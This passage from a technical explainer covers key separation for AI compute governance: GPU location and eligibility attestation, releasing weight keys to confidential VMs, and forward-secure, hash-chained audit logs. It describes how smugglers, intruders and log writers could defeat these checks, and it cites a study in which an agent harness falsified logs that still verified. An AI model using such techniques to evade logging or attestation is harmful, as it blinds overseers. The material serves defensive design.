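where ρ is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light and κ is the fraction of that speed at which the signal travels. In optical fibre κ is about two thirds, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark.

A fast reply can show that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is outside a forbidden area, because an operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away. Replies can't travel faster than light, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private links could make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. An attacker who controlled a landmark could also falsify the times.

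The chip's signature shows only which chip replied. The timing comes from the landmark's clock, so anyone reviewing the result later has to trust the landmark's records.

Researchers have built a basic version of location verification for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the end of November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If the developer rents GPUs from one of these providers, the GPUs may have to support claims about both location and eligibility.

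US law may soon require something similar. Congressional leaders have agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed in early December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). But the Act may not require chips to sign anything, because the version that a House committee passed in March has the Commerce Department choose among about four options, one of which is location pings (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

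| Claim | What it covers | Who relies on it | How long the chip's signature is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Firmware and settings now | The model's developer | Until the service releases the key or refuses |
| Computation | Work over weeks or months | A regulator or treaty inspector | Possibly years |
| Location | Distance from a landmark now | The chipmaker, exporter or government | Until the landmark has checked the reply |

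### The case for one key

A chip could use its attestation key to sign all three kinds of statement, each starting with a different label, such as "eligibility", "computation" or "location". The labels would prevent one kind of statement from being mistaken for another, as long as the hardware added them and verifiers checked them. TPMs already work in much the same way. Their attestation keys can sign reports on the machine's software, on the properties of other keys and on a log of the TPM's own commands.

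Using one key for all three statements also shows that they come from the same chip. With separate keys, an operator might move a GPU and leave behind the part that answers location challenges. Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing each chip's secret key in a TPM or something similar. If that TPM were a separate part on the circuit board, a quick reply would show where the TPM was, but not necessarily where the GPU was. Separate keys therefore need to be inside the same chip and have certificates that tie them to it.

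Sharing the key also saves work, because NVIDIA already certifies an attestation key in each GPU and runs a service for checking whether that key is still valid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports proposals to use the H100's existing security features for claims about both workload and location.

### The case for separate keys

Labels don't help if someone steals the key, and each of the three claims gives different people a reason to steal it. When a developer uses attestation to protect weights on rented servers, it usually assumes that the data centre won't physically attack the chips. *C8s* states this assumption explicitly. A location check has to work even if the person who has the chip wants to defeat it, and a smuggler can take the chip to a laboratory and attack it physically.

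*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) argues that a smuggler might extract a chip's keys, because NVIDIA's confidential computing isn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks. If the key that attests the chip's location also proves that the chip is eligible to receive model weights, a smuggler who extracts it to hide the location could also use it to request weights. A separate location key would help only if extracting it didn't also expose the other keys.

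Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. In a test on 24 H200 GPUs, they identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from one measurement, and every time from the better of two. Each measurement took about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who could make it run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for the chip to be about 2,900 km farther away over fibre. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also uses physical fingerprints, for rented GPUs that don't offer NVIDIA's attestation.

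Separate keys can also protect privacy. If the same key signs location replies to a government and eligibility reports to a developer, the two could match the messages by public key and work out which company was using which chips and where. Separate keys would not prevent this on an H100, because the certificate for each would still lead back to the same device identity key. The chip would need something like the TPM's certification authority, which can certify a key without identifying the device. Location checks gain little from hiding the device's identity, since the government has to know which chip it is locating.

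Revocation is simpler with separate keys. Suppose an operator misses several location checks and the government asks NVIDIA to revoke the chip's key. If that key also proves eligibility, the developer's servers will fail their next attestation, and the model may go offline because of a dispute unrelated to the weights. With a separate location key, the government could act on the location claim, and the developer could decide whether to keep using the chip. If a firmware version turns out to be unsafe, the developer can reject it without revoking any key by changing its list of acceptable measurements, and the chip can keep answering location checks.

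The case for a separate key is strongest for computation receipts, because people may need to check them for years and someone who stole the key could forge a backdated one. A thief would gain nothing by backdating eligibility or location statements, because those respond to fresh challenges. A separate receipt key could have its own cryptoperiod, after which the chip would destroy the private key.

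The H100's attestation key would be awkward to use for signing receipts because it changes when the measured firmware changes. A year of records might carry signatures from several attestation keys, and an inspector would have to link those keys through the device identity certificate.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that records how a model was trained and signs all its records with one key pair belonging to the platform. For production, the paper suggests giving each customer or project its own key, and perhaps using different keys for later stages such as deployment.

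Using one key with labels for eligibility and location statements is defensible if the hardware writes both and the same company handles revocation for both. Computation receipts should have a separate key from the start. The attestation key could certify that key, with a certificate that limits it to receipts. Verifiers would have to enforce that limit. Microsoft also had separate keys for consumer and business accounts, but the separation failed when its email software stopped checking which type of key had been used.

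## How does a server obtain the key to the weights?

A server that passes its attestation check still needs the keys that decrypt the weights. The key-management service has to send them over a network that the cloud provider controls, without letting anyone else read them. This delivery uses several more keys, each for a different purpose.

### Envelope encryption

The developer in the running example has encrypted each of its 400 weight files under its own weight-encryption key, and all 400 keys are derived from one random 32-byte secret. It encrypts that secret with a key-wrapping key, which stays inside the key-management service. Cryptographers call this two-layer arrangement envelope encryption. With AES-GCM, the wrapped secret is 60 bytes long, including a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag.

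Replacing the key-wrapping key means rewrapping only this secret, and adding a recipient means wrapping it once more. The developer could give 100 recipients the same encrypted files and wrap the secret separately for each, and the 100 wrapped copies would take up 6 kilobytes in total. But the recipients would then share one secret, which makes more sense for the developer's own data centres than for rival cloud providers.

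Rewrapping doesn't help if a thief already has the secret, or has both the old key-wrapping key and a copy of the old wrapped secret. In either case, the developer would have to re-encrypt the weights under a new secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key in a key-management service to protect too many copies of a model, because theft of that key could expose them all.

The outer layer can also use a public key. In *Create and Run AMD SEV-SNP Application*, a guide from the key-management vendor Fortanix, the model's owner creates a key pair in the key manager and encrypts the model with the public key. The machine that prepares the model therefore never needs a key that can decrypt it.

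### Releasing the keys, message by message

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, is for companies whose models run on a customer's servers. In the running example, the cloud provider operates the machines instead of the customer. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a TEE that contains a virtual computer with its own operating system. The developer builds the CVM's software, encrypts the weights and sets the policy for releasing keys. The operator starts the CVM but never receives the keys.

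NVIDIA's description of the key release mentions only "a secure channel". However, a configuration in NVIDIA's appendix uses a protocol from Confidential Containers, an open-source project, and the project's *KBS Attestation Protocol* gives the messages in detail. KBS stands for key broker service, the part of the key-management system that answers servers. With the developer's file keys added, the exchange works like this:

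1. **Request.** The CVM connects to the key broker over HTTPS and states which kind of CPU TEE it is running in. The broker's TLS key proves that the CVM has reached the real broker.
2. **Challenge.** The broker replies with a nonce and a session identifier.
3. **Evidence.** The CVM generates a fresh key pair and keeps the private half in its protected memory. Each of the server's eight GPUs signs a report with its attestation key. The CPU then signs its own report, which includes hashes covering the nonce, the fresh public key and the GPUs' reports.
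4. **Policy check.** An attestation service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with approved values. If they match, it issues a signed token that contains the results and the CVM's public key.
5. **Release.** The key-management service unwraps the secret with the key-wrapping key and derives the 200 file keys that this server needs, or 6,400 bytes in total. The broker encrypts them with a one-time symmetric key, and encrypts that key with the CVM's public key.
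6. **Decryption.** The CVM recovers the file keys with its private key, decrypts its 1 TB of weights and sends them to the GPUs under the session keys.

The broker's reply in step 5 is another use of envelope encryption, this time to protect keys in transit.

An intruder who controls the host, which is the provider's software outside the CVM, could forward genuine evidence but replace the CVM's public key with their own, hoping to receive the file keys. Putting the public key in the signed evidence prevents this attack. The substituted key would not match the hash in the CPU's report, so the broker would refuse the request. HTTPS alone would not prove that the connection ended inside the attested CVM.

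The hash of the GPU reports similarly stops anyone from removing or replacing a GPU's evidence in transit, or combining it with evidence from another machine, according to *Trustee Design Principles*, which describes the project's key-release software.

A stolen token is little use to a thief, because the broker encrypts its reply to the public key in the token. Such a token is therefore safer than the access tokens in the Microsoft attack, which gave access to anyone who held them. But someone who stole the key that signs these tokens could forge one containing their own public key.

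| If one key did both of these jobs | What would fail |
|---|---|
| Wrapping keys and encrypting weights | Any server that could decrypt the weights could also unwrap every other key wrapped under that key |
| Signing GPU reports and receiving file keys | A thief who extracted the GPU's key could decrypt recorded key releases, as well as forge reports |
| Proving the broker's identity and signing tokens | An intruder who stole the broker's TLS key could approve machines that had never passed attestation |
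| Receiving file keys and receiving users' requests | If several servers shared the private key to handle requests, each could open a key release meant for another |
| Encrypting stored weights and encrypting traffic to the GPU | The traffic could repeat a nonce used in storage, and so reuse part of the keystream that hides the weights |

In Cohere's service, servers share the key pair used to receive users' requests with other servers that have passed attestation, so that any of them can answer. This is a reasonable tradeoff for handling requests, but a key release is meant for one server and should use that server's own fresh key.

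The protocol supports RSA and elliptic-curve keys for the fresh key pair, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. An intruder who recorded the key release and copied the encrypted weights might be able to decrypt them years later, unless the surrounding HTTPS connection used quantum-resistant key exchange.

### What the policy has to decide

*Trustee Design Principles* separates the decision to release a key into two policies. One compares the hardware's evidence with approved values, and the other decides which keys a machine may have. The developer's two servers run the same software, so they produce the same software measurements. To give each server only its own 200 file keys, the key policy needs to use something that differs between them, such as the identities of their GPUs.

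The developer also has to keep the policy up to date. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, any change to the kernel, drivers or inference software changes the measurements, and the developer must approve the new values before the CVM can receive production keys. The developer should also withdraw the old values. Otherwise, if an old version has a security flaw, an intruder can start that version, pass the policy's checks to obtain the keys, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

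NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to "fail closed", meaning that it releases no key if any check fails. The tests in NVIDIA's appendix include a modified software image, a GPU with confidential computing switched off and expired verification data, and the system should release no key in any of these cases.

### Two variations

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version of the design that NVIDIA tested with Fortanix. One Fortanix product checks the attestation and issues a certificate, and another, the key manager, relies on that certificate to release the model key under an approved policy. In Fortanix's guide, the customer downloads the certificate authority's certificate from its own account and sends it to the model's owner, who configures the key manager to trust it. The authority's signing key is therefore as sensitive as an attestation key, because anyone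 who stole it could issue a certificate to a machine that had never passed the check. The owner also needs to know who controls the customer's account.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes sending the model provider's private decryption key to the TEE after attestation. This is risky if the same key pair protects several models, because one compromised TEE could decrypt them all. If the key-management service unwraps the file keys instead, the server receives only the keys for the files it needs.

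### One TEE or two?

In this design, the weights are readable in both the CVM and the GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design with a single TEE, inside the GPU. The GPU would obtain the weight-encryption key by presenting its own attestation and then decrypt the files, while the CPU passed along ciphertext it couldn't read. The weights would need no separate session keys, and a flaw in the CVM's operating system would no longer expose them.

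NVIDIA's architecture needs two TEEs. According to *Security Architecture*, a chapter of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Blackwell GPUs depend on a CPU TEE to isolate memory and verify code. The chapter cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls its own memory isolation and doesn't have to trust the CPU. For now, a developer renting B200s has to protect the weight-encryption key in the CVM and a separate set of session keys on the link to each GPU.

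A third option is to connect a GPU that lacks confidential computing directly to the CPU's TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure, partly because the weights cross the connection unencrypted.

### Where should the key-management service run?

A key-management service can run in the cloud provider's own system, on the developer's machines or inside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare these options:

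- **The cloud provider's service** is the most convenient, and may already know how to check attestations from the provider's TEEs. But an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights. The provider itself could also bypass the policy.
- **A service on the developer's own machines** keeps the key-wrapping key away from the provider. The developer then has to secure the service and its network connection, and write attestation checks that don't contain mistakes.
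- **A service inside the TEE that runs the model** generates the weight-encryption key there and never lets it out. This is the hardest to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

The third option matters most for very dangerous models. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft could do serious harm, and cover attackers up to the most capable nation-states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels when it is available, and also requires protection against physical attacks, audited and signed code, and a weight-encryption key generated and stored inside the TEE. They conclude that this effectively requires the third option.

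NVIDIA's reference architecture doesn't follow that rule. The developer encrypts the weights, then loads the keys into an on-premises key-management service (an "on-prem KMS"). If those premises belong to the server operator, the arrangement is weaker still. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the host could technically decrypt the weights if someone other than the model's owner runs the service and only software policies protect the keys.

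If the service stores the key only in TEE memory and every machine holding it shuts down, the encrypted weights become unreadable unless the developer has another copy of the key. The developer has two servers, so one TEE would need to pass the key to the other after checking its attestation, much as Cohere's servers share the key for user requests. This would still be key separation because the key would have only one purpose, but more machines would hold it.

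The newer *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, updated in June 2026, covers the highest level. It has 43 controls and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on facilities, hardware and staffing, which organisations have to plan years ahead. According to its *Security Architecture* chapter, commercial AI chips still fall short, in part because their makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Its *Open Questions* include whether commercial cryptographic hardware certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is good enough, or whether SL5 needs equipment that the US National Security Agency has approved for classified information.

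A developer that can't reach these levels can reduce how long its keys are exposed. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* notes that a server typically attests once, at startup. The CVM could then erase its file keys after loading the weights and request them again only when it restarts. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key-management service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights.

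### A separate key for signing the weights

Encryption hides the weights but doesn't prove who made them. In Fortanix's example, anyone with the public key could encrypt a different model, and the key manager would still decrypt it.

The release team's signature on the list of file hashes guards against this. According to NVIDIA's guide to its development process, a signature in OpenSSF's model-signing format also identifies the model's publisher and can cover supporting code, documentation and datasets. A rented server needs only the public key to check the signature, so the private signing key never has to reach it. The developer should put the public key in the CVM's measured software, so that an intruder can't replace it without causing attestation to fail.

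NVIDIA's appendix also separates signing from encryption, using cosign to sign the software image and ocicrypt to encrypt the model. The model still needs a signature when attestation is used, because NVIDIA allows a CVM to fetch encrypted weights after it has started, and measurements taken during startup wouldn't cover those files.

The developer can sign hashes of either the original weights or the encrypted files. If it signs hashes of the original weights, the signature remains valid when the developer re-encrypts the weights under a new secret, but a server can check the weights only after decrypting them. Publishing the list of hashes would also let outsiders see which files stayed the same between versions, so the developer may want to encrypt the list. If it signs hashes of the encrypted files, anyone can check the files before decryption, but the developer has to sign again each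 time it changes the encryption. Signing the original weights fits the running example better, because the same model has different ciphertext at each cloud provider.

### What can an attacker still read?

Once the weights reach the GPUs, the weight-encryption key no longer protects them. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs controls who can read the GPU's memory but doesn't encrypt it. Someone who physically probed the memory chips, or bypassed the controls through the firmware, could recover the weights.

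Other sources suggest that the GPU does encrypt its memory. Cohere lists memory-encryption keys for both the CPU and the GPU, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* refers to "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on a CPU TEE paired with a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. Neither explains how the GPU would do this, and NVIDIA's phrase may refer to the CPU's memory. Red Hat's more detailed account agrees with Jain and colleagues. It says that hardware firewalls protect a region of GPU memory and that the weights are decrypted before they enter it. A developer should assume that the weights in GPU memory are unencrypted.

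If the model is split across sixteen GPUs, an attack on one chip exposes at most 125 GB, or about 6% of the weights. But someone with access to the whole data centre could try to attack all sixteen. Jain and colleagues propose scattering and shuffling the weights in GPU memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They aim to make theft harder, and say that an attacker who can read the map of the memory layout could defeat the method.

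Whether traffic between GPUs is encrypted depends on the GPU generation. Hopper's multi-GPU mode doesn't encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, according to NVIDIA's release notes for its 580-series driver. Jain and colleagues describe NVLink traffic as encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, but NVIDIA's notes are the better authority on its own product. On Blackwell, NVIDIA supports encrypted NVLink connections among up to eight GPUs. The developer's model needs sixteen, so the traffic between its two servers needs separate encryption, with its own keys. The next generation, Rubin, extends confidential computing to a whole rack of GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

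On the B200, the same driver release also did not support key rotation, which replaces the session keys between the CPU and GPU while they are in use. A server that ran for months without restarting would therefore have used the same session keys for much longer than the day or week that NIST suggests.

Some information also remains unencrypted. Gu and colleagues found that, on the H100, the CPU's driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not the data that organises the command queue. An attacker who controls the host can find this data by searching memory for a table whose first entry is the table's own address. The data gives the attacker information about the GPU's activity but doesn't reveal the weights.

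These protections apply only if the operator turns on confidential computing. Jain and colleagues report that most AI models run without it, which they attribute to added delays of about 10 to 20%. Other measurements suggest a smaller slowdown. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput on H100s, and NVIDIA measured losses of 1 to 7.5% on newer B300s. Without confidential computing, the weights cross the connection between the CPU and GPU unencrypted. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack that reconstructed a neural network exactly from that traffic alone.

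## Which keys should authenticate audit logs, and who should hold them?

The key-management service should record every release of file keys and every change to its release policy. These records matter most after a break-in, when an intruder who has taken over the logging machine wants to change earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik note in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that an experienced attacker often attacks the logging system first.

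Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, aim to stop someone who takes over a machine from reading earlier log entries, or from changing or deleting them without detection. They limit the goal to this because cryptography can't protect entries written after the break-in, when the intruder controls what the machine writes, and can't stop anyone from deleting a file. They add that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted computer can instead send each entry there immediately. The developer should do this where possible, but an intruder may cut the connection, and outsiders would still have to trust whoever keeps the copy.

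### MACs, signatures and hash chains

The developer can use the log-authentication key to compute either MACs or signatures. An auditor who can check MACs can also forge them, so if the auditor and the developer later disagree about an entry, nobody can tell from its MAC which of them wrote it. Signatures therefore suit logs that outsiders have to check, while MACs are adequate if only the developer checks the log.

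Authenticating each entry separately doesn't reveal a missing entry or a change of order. A hash chain does, because each value depends on every earlier entry. If Lⱼ is the jth entry and H is a hash function, the chain is:

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ Lⱼ)

Changing entry 2 changes Y₂ and every later value. But hashing needs no key, so an intruder can edit an entry and recompute the rest of the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges that a complete rewrite of its chain can be detected only by comparing the chain with a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere. A MAC or signature on each chain value prevents the rewrite, unless the intruder also steals the key.

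### A new key after every entry

A log is forward-secure if stealing today's key doesn't help anyone forge yesterday's entries. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property for audit logs. Schneier and Kelsey achieve it by replacing the key after every entry. The logging machine starts by sharing a secret key, A₁, with a trusted machine. For each entry, it then does the following:

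1. It computes the next chain value, Yⱼ.
2. It computes Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ) and stores Yⱼ and Zⱼ with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards to get an old key from a new one. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can compute every later key and check every MAC.

Suppose an intruder breaks in just after the third entry:

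| Entry | Event | MAC key | Can the intruder get the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service releases 200 file keys to server 1 | A₁ | No, the machine has erased it |
| 2 | Service releases 200 file keys to server 2 | A₂ | No, the machine has erased it |
| 3 | Administrator logs in from an unknown address | A₃ | No, the machine has erased it |
| 4 | Whatever the intruder chooses to write | A₄ | Yes, it is in the machine's memory |

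The third entry records the break-in, so the intruder wants to replace it with something harmless. Replacing it would change Y₃, and the intruder can't compute a matching Z₃ without A₃. But the intruder can write a false fourth entry with a valid MAC, because the machine still holds A₄.

The auditor has to check every MAC, not just the last. The intruder could edit entry 3, recompute Y₃, leave the old Z₃ in place, and add a fourth entry with correct values for both Y₄ and Z₄. In Schneier and Kelsey's procedure for checking a log remotely, the trusted machine receives only the final chain value and its MAC, so it would accept this log. Ma and Tsudik call this a delayed detection attack, because the trusted machine detects the change only when it later receives the whole log and checks Z₃.

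The intruder could also delete entry 3 and add nothing. Entries 1 and 2 would still pass every check, so an auditor who doesn't know how many entries to expect would notice nothing. But the next entry would now be the third, which needs A₃, so the log could receive no more valid entries. If the developer has the service write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, a log that stops growing will look suspicious. Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate wastes a machine's resources, but at 500 bytes per entry this would add only 720 KB a day to a quiet key-release log.

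Ma and Tsudik's solution is to combine all the MACs into one running tag and erase the separate ones. To cut the log back to two entries, the intruder would need the tag from just after entry 2, which the machine has overwritten. But one altered entry makes the whole log fail verification, without showing which entry changed. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues present Nitro, which also saves encrypted copies of the running tag now and then, so an auditor can narrow down where the change occurred. Without the encryption, an intruder could put an old tag back and delete the entries after it.

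All these schemes require the machine to authenticate an entry and replace the key before the intruder takes control. Many logging programs queue events and process them later, which gives the intruder time to edit the queue. Nitro computes its tags inside the operating system's kernel as events occur. In heavy-load tests it lost almost no entries, while the other systems lost 31 to 98%. Such losses matter for a busy server's detailed logs, but much less for a service that releases file keys only when a server starts.

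### Who holds the first key?

Anyone who has A₁ can compute every later key and forge the whole log, so neither the logging machine's administrators nor the auditor should keep a copy. Ma and Tsudik also describe a version with two running tags that start from different secrets. The auditor gets one secret and a trusted server keeps the other, so the server can detect a forgery by the auditor. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes a variant that uses a fresh piece of a long key for each entry and then erases that piece, while the verifier keeps a safe copy of the key.

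Signatures remove the need to share a secret. The developer could create a new key pair for its log every day. At midnight, the log service would use the old private key to sign the new public key and the day's last chain value, then destroy the old private key. An intruder who broke in on Thursday afternoon could rewrite Thursday's entries but not Wednesday's. If the developer changed keys every hour, the intruder could rewrite fewer past entries.

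Some auditors should be able to read only part of a log. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry with its own key, derived from Aⱼ, the entry's type and the label "Encryption Key". An auditor who receives that key can read the entry but can't work out Aⱼ, so they can't change the entry without detection. Reading and authenticating thus use separate keys, even though both keys come from one secret.

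### Why not use a key the developer already has?

Using the weight-encryption key for the log's MACs would expose the weights to auditors. It would also rule out changing the key after every entry, because the developer would have to re-encrypt the weights each time.

The attestation key belongs to a GPU in a rented server, while the key-management service that writes the log may run on the developer's own machines. When the rental ends, the GPU and its key stay with the cloud provider, but auditors may need to rely on the log for years afterwards. The key also changes when the GPU's firmware does, rather than on the log's schedule.

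Using the same key for attestation and log signing would also put evidence at risk. If someone steals an attestation key and uses it to obtain file keys, the log's record of their release may be the developer's best clue. If the stolen key also signs the log, the thief could forge a different record.

If an attestation key also signs log text, an attacker could get it to sign a false hardware report, unless the key is restricted like a TPM's. The attacker might not need to break into the logging system, because log entries often include text from outsiders, such as a user's prompt, a file name or an error message.

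### The case for hardware-signed logs

A developer that controls its log's private key can sign false entries. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for running models on users' devices, objects that server-side logs are "self-certifying". It proposes that a TPM use its attestation key to sign a record of each model response. The software passes the record to the TPM as extra data for a quote, a signed report on the machine's state. An auditor checks the quote, the software measurements, the identity of the model and the hash of the response.

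Putting each log record in a TPM quote links it to the software that was running, and nobody needs to create or certify another key. The record goes in a fixed field of the quote, so it can't be mistaken for a measurement. But the TPM doesn't check whether the record is true. An intruder who takes over the software after startup could have the TPM sign false records, and the measurements might still look normal. The intruder could also get new quotes for a rewritten log, although a careful auditor would notice this from the clock reading in each quote.

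Hardware signatures also change whom the auditor has to trust. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes a mathematical way to check model outputs, notes that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware. If the AI provider signs the receipt instead, the auditor has to trust the party they suspect.

A good compromise is for the hardware to attest to a separate log key. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes a system, CORDE, that does this. CORDE runs AI agents inside a TEE and lets a user's data leave only after a log has recorded the exact data, its recipient and the reason. The log runs in another TEE, which generates a fresh signing key pair and never releases the private key.

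Before sending any data, the user verifies the agent service's attestation. The service reports the log's expected measurements and public key. When it connects to the log, it checks the log's attestation and confirms that the log holds the matching private key. The user later checks the log's signatures with the same public key. This prevents the provider from writing disclosures to one log and showing the user another, even if both logs run approved software. The log service also keeps a separate key that encrypts saved conversations.

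CORDE's key exists only in the TEEs of the machines that run the log. If too many of these machines crash, a replacement log has to start with a new key, and users can't retrieve the old log under its original identity. Shiina and colleagues treat this as a failure that users will notice. A developer with a legal duty to keep logs would also need copies of the signed records elsewhere.

### How long must old entries remain verifiable?

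Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Whether the duty covers the developer's model depends on how people use it.

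Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. This is shorter than the one to three years NIST suggests for using a private signature key, but the six months start when each entry is written, so an entry may have to be kept after the key that signed it is retired. Suppose the developer signs its log with one key throughout 2027 and 2028, then destroys the private key on 31 December 2028. An entry from that day must remain available until the end of June 2029. If the system runs for six years, the log will need three such keys, and auditors will need all three public keys.

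The Act doesn't require any particular cryptographic protection. European and international standards bodies are writing more detailed logging standards. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that, in late September 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and the European prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval.

Keeping logs for a long time can conflict with privacy, because they may contain personal data. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and a record of each decision. The chain hashes don't cover the encrypted contents, so the chain still verifies after the erasure.

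### Timestamps and public logs

An auditor can check an old signature after the developer has destroyed the private key, but a thief who copied the key beforehand could still backdate a false entry. To guard against this, the developer sends the latest chain value to an independent timestamp authority, which signs it together with the current time. An hourly timestamp covers every earlier entry in the chain, and the authority never sees the entries. A backdated entry isn't part of any chain value that the authority signed at the time. The authority's key will also expire, so the developer should obtain a new timestamp on the old one before then.

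A public append-only log offers similar evidence without depending on one authority's clock. It usually arranges entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs until one value, the root, is left. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is:

H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

To prove that the root includes entry 3, the developer supplies the entry along with the hashes h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The auditor uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the published one. For a log of about a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

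Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses these trees on a large scale. The log's operator can also prove that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other signed statements. It is a standard from the SCITT working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An issuer signs a statement and registers it with a transparency service, which returns a receipt showing that the statement is in its log.

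The developer could publicly register its audit log's Merkle root every day. In 2034, an auditor could then check an entry from 2028 with the old public key, a Merkle proof and the registered root. A thief with the 2028 private key could sign a new entry but couldn't add it to a root already registered. This protection would hold even if a quantum computer could recover the old signing key, because forging the proof would also require breaking the hash function.

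The operator of a public log could still show different histories to different people. To catch this, readers have to compare roots, or independent witnesses have to sign them. Running the log in-house helps less. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log in the operator's own trust domain doesn't remove the need to trust the operator.

*NovaFabric* (2026) combines these methods for AI agents. It signs a record of each complete session, adds a trusted timestamp and enters the record in a separate Merkle log for each customer.

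*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes roots on a blockchain instead. The paper argues that this is worth the extra cost mainly when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral third party. If they have, a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. The developer and its auditors can choose one in advance, so they probably don't need a blockchain.

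### What do recent designs cost?

Recent measurements suggest that authenticating AI logs is cheap compared with running the models.

| Design | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| CORDE, by Shiina and colleagues | 43 milliseconds per record; agent tasks took 0.44% longer |
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging |
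| *AuditWeave* (2026), a log for AI-assisted data processing | About 22 microseconds per event, or 44,600 events a second on one processor core |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a system for identifying and controlling agents | 174 microseconds for all checks on a request with one tool call |

The figures aren't directly comparable. CORDE's is the largest because the agent has to wait for a network of three machines to confirm each record before it can send data out. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks in which an agent used simulated apps, and the average task time rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Their log handled about 880 records a second, which they estimate is enough for 7,300 such tasks at once.

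The other three ran on single machines. In *AuditWeave*, hash chaining took 22 microseconds, 93 times as long as adding entries to an ordinary list, but this is negligible compared with a one-second model call.

Publishing the roots more often costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that publishing one root per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one event a second, that schedule would leave up to 100 seconds of history unprotected by a published root at any time.

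The last entry in a log needs extra protection. In their tests, a hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed them at the last, because no later entry depended on it. Merkle roots closed this gap. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has the same weakness even though it signs its entries, because nothing records how long its log should be.

### A second record under a different key

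None of these keys can show that the log is complete or true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and usually write their logs. They made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. Its hash chain passed every check because the harness had computed it over the false records.

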